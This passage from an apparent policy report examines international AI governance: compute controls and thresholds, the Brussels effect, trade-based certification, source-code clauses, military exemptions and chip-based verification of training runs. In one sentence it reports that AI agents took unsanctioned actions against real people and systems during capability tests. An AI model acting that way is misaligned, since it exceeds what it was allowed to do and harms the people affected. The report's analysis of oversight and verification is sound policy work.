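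The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this behaviour in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because it is cheaper for everyone to use the same payment system or the same chip manufacturer. A state with legal power over a hub can use the hub to gather information about others, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and American and European pressure later led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

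American chip policy now requires exporters to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and BIS can refuse the licence. China's mineral controls work in much the same way, since officials have to know the final user to refuse sales to the American military.

Neofunctionalists expect states that depend on one another to want more common rules. Farrell and Newman's argument suggests that the weaker party may instead try to escape its dependence, as China is doing with chips and the United States with minerals. Dependence can still restrain both sides, and the Busan truce held for a year largely because each could hurt the other. But the two governments only suspended some of their own controls for a fixed period. Neither accepted a common rule or gave an outside body any authority.

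### Reporting, thresholds and limits on buyers

How much states disagree about compute depends on what a common rule would do. States could agree to collect the same reports on large data centres, to regulate training runs above the same size, or to refuse chips to the same buyers.

Common reporting on chips, ownership and electricity use would be the easiest to harmonise. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing such records across borders can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips.

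That example also shows why China might refuse. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and an honest Chinese register would help American officials find the smuggling routes. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should identify their customers so that the United States can monitor a rival. Reports on buildings and electricity would therefore be easier to agree on than reports on who rents the chips.

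Common training thresholds would be somewhat harder. In principle they treat American and Chinese companies alike, but a regulator cannot tell from outside how much computation a training run used, so each government would need access to the other's records or considerable trust. Existing thresholds also already differ. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while the diffusion rule set the threshold for its controls on model weights at 10²⁶ (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025).

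Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train models more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in January 2027 and about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in January 2028. The 2028 figure is below both the European and American thresholds.

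As chips become faster and cheaper, more developers can afford training runs above the compute threshold. Regulators would then receive reports on many models far behind the frontier, but miss some efficient models that are as capable as those the threshold originally covered.

Limits on hardware become outdated for the same reason. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its peak, then 750 of them would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations but about sixteen months to complete 1.25 × 10²⁵. An agreement on thresholds would therefore need a procedure for revising them.

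Shared limits on who may buy chips would cause the most conflict. China can hardly join a rule intended to keep chips from Chinese companies. Even allies disagree about the cost. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, so a stricter limit on chipmaking machines would hurt this Dutch company more than many American ones.

### Agreement among allies and agreement between rivals

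The United States has brought many of its allies together on compute through Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India followed in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. By then it had 24 member countries, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

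Pax Silica brings together companies from most steps of the supply chain, though Taiwan began with only guest status. It is partly defensive, since it aims to reduce dependence on China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, described India's signing as a refusal of "weaponised dependency". But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators see it as a club whose members could use chokepoints themselves.

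Cooperation in Pax Silica has already spread from supply chains to AI regulation, as neofunctionalists would predict. But in June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, rather than a safety rule, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Governments that cooperate to build data centres faster may well agree that safety rules should be light.

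Membership of Pax Silica has not given the allies a say over American export controls. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are members, yet the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to them. Israeli chip designers also face new restrictions. Singapore's government had to ask Washington how the rule would apply. American rules may become common in practice because everyone needs American technology, but the other members have not agreed to them and Washington can change them alone.

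These allies could still harmonise compute rules first if they began with reporting. A common reporting form would spare operators repeated paperwork and give the United States better information about smuggling. In return, its partners would want secure access to chips, perhaps through an exemption from individual licences for countries that report properly. The diffusion rule offered a similar exchange, as does Belfield's plan. Once the reports were reliable, the allies could use them to check a common training threshold.

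Compute is a poor place for the United States and China to start harmonising rules. Both want to trade in some chips and minerals, but each also wants to stop depending on the other, and AI summits have so far not addressed chips. Neither government would accept limits on buyers, and detailed reports would expose smuggling and rented capacity. At most, the two might exchange electricity figures for their largest data centres. This would reveal little, since most of these sites are already visible by satellite, but the figures would not show what anyone was training there.

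## Can trade rules carry AI safety standards across borders?

Few governments control any part of the chip supply chain, but every government can decide which AI products companies may sell in its territory. A state with a large market can therefore influence developers over whom it has no other power, by making compliance with its safety rules a condition of entry. Companies sometimes apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than several. States can also accept one another's tests or adopt common technical standards.

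### Safety as a condition of entry

The EU's AI Act applies to any company whose models reach users in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of control. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In August 2026, the AI Office also sent its first formal requests for information, including to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

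Rules of this kind apply mainly when a company wants to sell something. Huijts notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. This is a serious gap because some dangers appear before a product is released. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and systems during capability tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

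### Shared tests and standards

Mutual recognition saves exporters from repeating tests, but a government may hesitate to depend entirely on a foreign regulator. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggest that Britain accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

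Common report formats could help AI safety standards spread across borders. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing the safety report that the EU's code of practice requires. The team can write it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. If a shared report costs less than a separate one for each country, companies will choose it without a treaty. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer a domestic test, even an expensive one, because it trains local evaluators.

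The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The states and companies that write an international AI standard can therefore influence many national laws. But the agreement covers goods, and most customers use frontier models as online services. The WTO's rules on standards are weaker for services, so an international standard could carry more legal weight for a robot than for the model that controls it.

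### Does the Brussels effect still hold for AI?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for other markets without negotiating. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes its two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules worldwide, and in the *de jure* form, other governments copy them. The *de facto* effect requires a large market and a capable regulator with strict rules. It must also be hard for companies to move their business elsewhere and expensive for them to make a separate European version. The EU's data protection law met these conditions well. Apple and Google adopted its standards globally, and it influenced laws in California and Brazil.

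In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought a *de facto* effect was particularly likely among large American companies with "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring and credit decisions. Nobody can test that prediction properly yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

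The evidence from companies so far is modest. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. That leaves roughly 96 non-EU companies, or about 3% of the sample, and a company can cite a law without changing what it does.

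*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found even less influence. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act in its privacy documents, although developers in many countries used the vocabulary of EU data protection law. This is weak evidence, because developers would not normally describe their tests for dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy.

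Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as an exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

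Whether EU rules for frontier models spread abroad depends largely on whether developers can comply without changing the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe, so the rules stay local. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and making a different model for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for safeguards that developers train into the model, such as refusing to help design a pathogen, but less so for reports and filters that they can add or remove by country.

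Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Several signatories already had voluntary safety policies, so their signatures do not show how much the EU changed their behaviour.

Politics has also become less favourable to the Brussels effect. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok notes that many countries now want their own language models and control over their own data, while the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price". In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026)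 argues that the AI Act's costs fall mainly on American companies and could weaken the United States against China. Rules for selling software to consumers can therefore become part of a dispute about national security.

### Certifying states instead of companies

The Brussels effect depends on rules that one market writes by itself. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that states write the rules together and use trade to enforce them. Their plan, called jurisdictional certification, would work as follows:

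1. National regulators agree on minimum safety standards, and a group of like-minded states creates an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and large data centres. Their example thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
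3. The organisation checks whether the state has suitable laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state. It does not certify individual companies or models, though it can monitor companies for a state that lacks the staff.
4. Certified states refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also withhold chips, models and other inputs from those states.
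5. In the stronger version, a state must apply these restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties: punishing a violator is usually a burden, and each state would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan, a state that did not enforce the restrictions would lose access to the certified markets. But if one or two large markets left, others could follow. Licensing would also cover models during development, which the AI Act mostly does not.

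Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators supervise companies, because foreign inspectors might learn valuable secrets. This only partly solves the problem, because the international organisation may need to know about the latest training methods to write good standards, and a state with leading developers might refuse to share them.

The plan covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They chose this scope because companies develop most of the leading models, governments are already discussing how to regulate companies, and arms control is slow and often fails. They also hope that civilian rules will set an informal standard for military AI and give states experience with monitoring that they could use later. That is an argument for spillover,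 but the plan ties safety rules to trade from the start rather than requiring economic integration first. It leaves military AI for separate negotiations.

Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak ones. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they concede that it is hard to know how much this reduced money laundering. The task force has the support of the countries with the largest financial centres, but an AI organisation without the United States would have to ask its members to give up many of the best models.

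Tracing AI through supply chains would be difficult too. If Japan were certified, it might have to refuse a Brazilian car whose brakes were designed using a model from an uncertified country. Customs officers could not detect the model's use by inspecting the car, so they would depend on company records.

### How earlier trade rules can hinder later safety rules

A government that has promised open trade may later have to defend a safety rule as an exception to that promise. WTO panels often ask whether such a rule is necessary. They consider how important its aim is, how much the rule contributes to it, how far the rule restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions they propose would probably pass this test if they reduced the risks effectively. However, a panel might decide that testing each imported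 model was a less restrictive alternative to excluding everything from an uncertified state.

A dispute over shrimp shows how trade rules could carry safety standards across borders. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that were different but comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI certification scheme would therefore be legally safer if it accepted different national rules that gave similar protection.

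Some trade agreements forbid governments to demand a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Software companies wanted these clauses because a government could pass their code to local competitors. The concern is reasonable for frontier AI, since leaked code can help a rival or a criminal. But the clauses are an obstacle to safety rules, because a regulator may need to see code to check how a developer trained a model or whether its safeguards work.

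| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Main room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), signed in 2018 | Source code of mass-market software as a condition of import, sale or use | The clause does not cover software for critical infrastructure, and regulators can order changes to code. It has no specific exception for inspections |
| United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, sale or use | A regulator or court can obtain either one for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or legal proceeding |
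| EU and Britain, 2021 | Source code | Exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the safety of online users |
| EU and New Zealand, in force since 2024 | Source code as a condition of import, sale or use | Regulators and product-testing bodies can inspect code before or after sale to check compliance with the law |

The negotiators of the first two agreements finished before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and probably did not have independent audits of frontier models in mind. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in WTO talks, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies.

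### An auditor asks to see a model

Suppose Canada required an independent safety audit before any frontier model went on sale, and its regulator hired a private laboratory to examine an American company's model.

The auditor could first send the model thousands of questions and study the answers. This requires no source code, so the USMCA clause would not prevent it. The auditor might then ask for the training code and the software that blocks dangerous requests. These are source code, and the audit is a condition of sale, so Canada would have to rely on the exception for regulators.

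The company could object that a routine audit of every model is not a "specific" examination, and that a private laboratory is not a regulatory body. Canada could answer that its regulator had ordered an examination of one named model and that the laboratory was acting on the regulator's behalf. The wording permits both arguments, but Canada could strengthen its position by opening a separate case for each model, having the regulator receive the code itself, and letting the auditor read it only on a secure computer.

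The auditor might also want the model's weights. These are numbers, not instructions written by a programmer, so they are probably not source code. A company could still argue that the weights express an algorithm, which the agreement defines broadly as a sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. Canada could reply that the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

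If the developer were Japanese, the Trans-Pacific Partnership would apply and Canada could not use an inspection exception. It would have to show that the model was not mass-market software, or defend the audit as necessary under the general exceptions. An EU auditor would have much less trouble under the New Zealand agreement, because its negotiators worked after the Commission had proposed the AI Act and expressly allowed checks before sale. States that sign trade agreements before they agree on safety rules can avoid much of this problem by copying that exception, naming independent auditors in it and stating whether it covers model weights.

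### Leaving trade commitments for security reasons

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state break its trade commitments to protect its essential security interests. The state can withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests. It can also take "any action which it considers necessary" relating to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for armed forces, or during "war or other emergency in international relations". The article also covers duties under the UN Charter. The WTO's services agreement has a similar exception, which would apply to models that companies sell online.

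For decades governments disputed whether a state could decide for itself that the security exception applied. A WTO panel gave the first ruling in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking goods in transit. The panel decided that it could check whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. If there was, the state could judge for itself which measures were necessary, provided it acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to its security. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met this standard.

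Later panels were less willing to accept security arguments. In 2020 a panel accepted some Saudi measures against a Qatari broadcaster, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had no plausible connection to security. In December 2022 panels rejected American security arguments for steel and aluminium tariffs and for labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong, because neither situation was serious enough to count as an emergency.

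The United States maintains that no panel can review its security decisions, and it appealed against the 2022 WTO rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a ruling under appeal has no legal force. The USMCA gives governments still more freedom because its security exception does not list the circumstances in which it applies.

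A government that wanted to keep out a dangerous foreign model might struggle to prove an emergency under Article XXI, the security exception, but it could often rely on the ordinary exception for protecting life and health. The security exception is a bigger problem for agreements that offer trade as a reward for safety. A country might open its laboratories to inspectors in return for chips, then lose the chips when the supplier cited national security. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the matter was not suitable for WTO dispute settlement. Article XXI's information clause could also let a government withhold the results of sensitive cyberattack tests from its trading partners.

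### What trade agreements say about AI

The WTO has no agreement specifically on AI, although its *World Trade Report* for 2025 estimated that AI could raise the value of world trade by nearly 40% by 2040. In July 2024, a group of WTO members published a text on electronic commerce that covers matters such as electronic signatures and consumer protection, but it has no chapter on AI and no source-code clause.

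The members of the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and, later, South Korea) "shall endeavour to promote" frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. A government could meet this duty by publishing voluntary guidance, so another member would struggle to win a case against it over an untested model.

Recent American deals focus more on investment and on keeping technology from rivals. In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that promised cooperation between their AI institutes but was not legally binding. Washington paused it that December because of disagreements over other trade barriers, so disputes unrelated to safety put the safety cooperation at risk. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and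 planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones to prevent technology leaks. Malaysia's October 2025 agreement with the United States contains firmer commitments to align with American export controls.

None of these agreements contains an enforceable duty to test a frontier model before release, to report a serious incident or to stop training a dangerous system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is aiming for a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over, but this is still only an ambition.

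Trade agreements can include enforceable obligations on subjects other than trade. Under the USMCA's labour rules, the United States can suspend tariff benefits for goods from a particular Mexican factory that denies workers their union rights. Negotiators could draft a similar penalty for a developer that released a model without running the agreed tests. The labour rules work largely because Mexican factories need the American market, but a penalty on frontier developers would fall mainly on American companies.

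## How do defence interests limit common rules?

Defence limits common rules most visibly through exemptions for military uses. AI agreements usually exclude these uses from the start, so they seldom need a clause for armed forces like the security clauses in trade agreements, which let a government set aside a promise it has made. Governments also struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, fear what inspectors might learn, and want to keep any lead they have. Sometimes their security officials take control of civilian AI as well.

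### Military exemptions in AI agreements

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) excludes any AI system that a supplier sells or a customer uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is a ministry or a private company, and even if the system started as a civilian product. Recital 24 justifies it mainly on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The first of these reasons reflects the same reluctance to share control that defeated the European Defence Community in 1954.

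The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, exempts defence more fully than national security in its convention on AI. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, such as intelligence work, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

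The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, both "limited to the non-military domain". Governments discuss military AI separately. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and a 2025 resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records. Even with defence excluded from the civilian work, the United States strongly objected when the General Assembly approved the scientific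 panel's 40 members, Newsday (2026) reported.

Two of these exemptions rest on founding treaties that predate AI policy. The European Commission (2025) traces the convention's exclusion of defence to the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, and the AI Act's exclusion rests on the EU treaties. Even if civilian cooperation builds some trust, negotiators would have to amend a founding treaty or use another organisation to narrow these exemptions. There is no sign yet of pressure in the EU to narrow the exclusion. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed other parts of Article 2 but left the military exclusion as it was.

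It is often unclear where an exemption ends. The AI Act covers public security, which includes most police work, but excludes national security, and an operation against a terrorist group may involve both. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on Verfassungsblog, argues that the two are hard to separate in practice and that the exclusion contradicts earlier European case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government that makes telecoms companies hand over data cannot escape EU privacy law just by citing national security. A future judgment might therefore narrow the exclusion, but unless that happens, governments have a reason to describe borderline work as national security.

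### One model sold to the public and to an army

On a plain reading of the AI Act, an American developer that sells a frontier model to the European public still has duties for that model even if it also sells it to the French army. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build with them. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that duties can apply at both levels and can fall on different companies. Article 2(3) excludes military systems but does not mention models.

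Those duties begin when the model first becomes available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the developer must document technical information about the model. Developers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

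| What happens | Duties for the model | Duties for the system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells a chatbot to the public | All the model duties apply | Ordinary duties apply, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI |
| The army uses the same model to analyse drone footage | The existing duties continue | None under the Act |
| The developer trains a special version for the army alone | Unclear | None under the Act |
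| The army lends its system to a civilian flood-relief agency | The existing duties continue | The Act applies, and the agency must make sure that the system complies |
| The developer sells one system to both the army and the police | The existing duties continue | The developer must make the system comply, but the army's use stays outside the Act |

The hardest case is a special version of a model made for an army. The Commission could argue that Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes only AI systems, so the duties on models still apply. The developer could answer that the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and that this protection would mean little if the Commission could inspect a model made for an army. The outcome could also depend on how much the developer changed the original model, since the Commission does not treat every modification as a new model.

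Even where the military exemption is legally clear, it can keep faults that affect civilians from being reported. If a model misidentifies vehicles during a military exercise, the same fault might affect a civilian rescue service. But the army may classify the failure, and the developer can report only what it knows. Governments could reduce this risk by giving armed forces a secure channel for reporting a model's faults without describing the operation.

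Military AI systems also move into civilian use. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, a legal researcher explains that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. But developers may have trained the system on classified data, which a civilian regulator might not be able to examine.

### Why AI is hard to bring under arms control

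A rule for civilian models can exempt the armed forces, but a limit on military AI has to distinguish military from civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost every technology is dual use to some degree. It argues that arms control depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

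States can more easily tell military and civilian uses of a technology apart if the two look different, need different development work, appear in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. If they look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. How widely the technology has spread affects how much else those inspections reveal. An inspector who visits a factory to count one kind of drone may also learn about the country's other drones and its commercial secrets.

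| | The technology has few uses | The technology has spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Example: mature long-range missiles | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection. Example: warships |
| **Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Examples: drones and cyber weapons |

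Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost all the technologies in the dead zone. Outside it, the form of the agreements usually fits the theory. For example, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship easy to recognise.

Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They raised no concern that inspections would expose the rest of their defences, and they saw some benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

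Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed, but the two countries agreed on detailed missile inspections in 1987 and 1991, so hostility alone cannot explain the failure. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some satellites built for other jobs could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would disclose too much about American military and civilian space technology. Verification may also have been a convenient objection, because the administration was working on space-based missile defences that a ban could have restricted.

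Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems run on similar chips and learn by similar methods, and signs of military purpose may lie deep in the software. AI is also entering so many products and weapons that inspecting one system could reveal weaknesses in others. They returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, arguing that armies could convert some civilian AI to military use in hours, where older technologies took months. They also reject an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors would have to see far more than nuclear inspectors do.

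The theory fits the use of finished models better than it fits their training. A finished model is cheap to run and can be used almost anywhere, but training a frontier model still requires a very large data centre. A rule about the size of training runs, or about tests required before release, could apply to every model, whatever its purpose. In that respect, frontier training is closer to nuclear technology than to drones. The comparison is imperfect because the data centre that trains a model may also serve banks, hospitals and defence contractors.

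Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour when they cannot limit capabilities. States might forbid cyberattacks on hospitals, for instance, without trying to count cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for a single cyberattack, but it is a poor answer to the danger that developers lose control of a very capable model.

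### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors might ask for a supposedly civilian model's code, training data and records of use to find out whether it was helping to plan air strikes. The data could show what a country's satellites and radars can detect, and the records could reveal which operations the model supports. With a copy of the weights, a rival could search for inputs that make the model fail, then use them in a war. As with the nuclear inspections proposed in 1946, inspectors' visits could also reveal targets for bombing or sabotage.

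Earlier arms treaties protected military secrets by restricting inspectors. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where they could go, and inspections under the 1987 missile treaty stopped after a fixed period. Such limits are less reassuring for AI, because a rival that copies a model's weights has the whole model.

Verification researchers have therefore looked for facts that states could check without handing over the models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method for large training runs:

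1. States track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights but does not reveal them.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors check a random sample of chips. The developer has to show which training run produced each fingerprint, and inspectors can have parts of the run repeated in a data centre that both sides trust.

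The sample can be fairly small. If a developer used 1% of its registered chips for a secret training run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the register is complete and that nobody has tampered with the chips, but a government could try to make both assumptions false.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several independent checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Some would use security features in the chips or separate monitoring devices attached to them. Others would rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent.

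This research weakens the claim in Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 chapter that the security risks of transparency inevitably outweigh the benefits. If the methods work, a state could show that it had kept to a limit on training without disclosing the model. The methods would help much less with a rule on military use, because a fingerprint can show where a model came from but not whether an officer is using it to write supply orders or to select targets.

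### The fear of losing a lead

Better verification would not persuade a government that expects a limit to deprive it of a military advantage. A government that is ahead wants to keep its lead, while one that is behind does not want a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent. Vaynman and Volpe cite China as an example of the second, because it appears unwilling to discuss nuclear arms control until it has caught up with the United States.

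How much military advantage AI will bring is still uncertain. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because no one could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a leading state would give up less by accepting limits than its leaders may think.

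Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack or race even if the advantage is imaginary. He advises whichever country leads in AI not to oversell its military potential, but notes that this will be difficult because companies attract investment by making large claims for their products.

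### Armed forces as customers

Armed forces also have a more immediate interest in frontier AI because they buy it. The US Defense Department contracts out most of its AI work to private companies, according to *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023). In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such contracts give developers a reason to defend the exemptions, and defence ministries a reason to oppose civilian rules that might delay their suppliers' next models.

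A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how little law there is on what armies may do with frontier AI models. Anthropic's terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

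Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a company deciding how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. It might still accept the same limits in a treaty, which governments would write themselves. The episode makes voluntary company rules look like a weak substitute for such a treaty, because a government can punish a supplier that insists on restrictions or turn to a competitor.

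Military organisations can also strengthen opposition to limits. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Like the common institutions that neofunctionalists describe, a military command may seek more responsibilities, and these would depend on autonomous weapons remaining legal. But a single command would make it clearer who was responsible for testing those weapons and for keeping to any limits that governments accepted.

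### When security officials control civilian models

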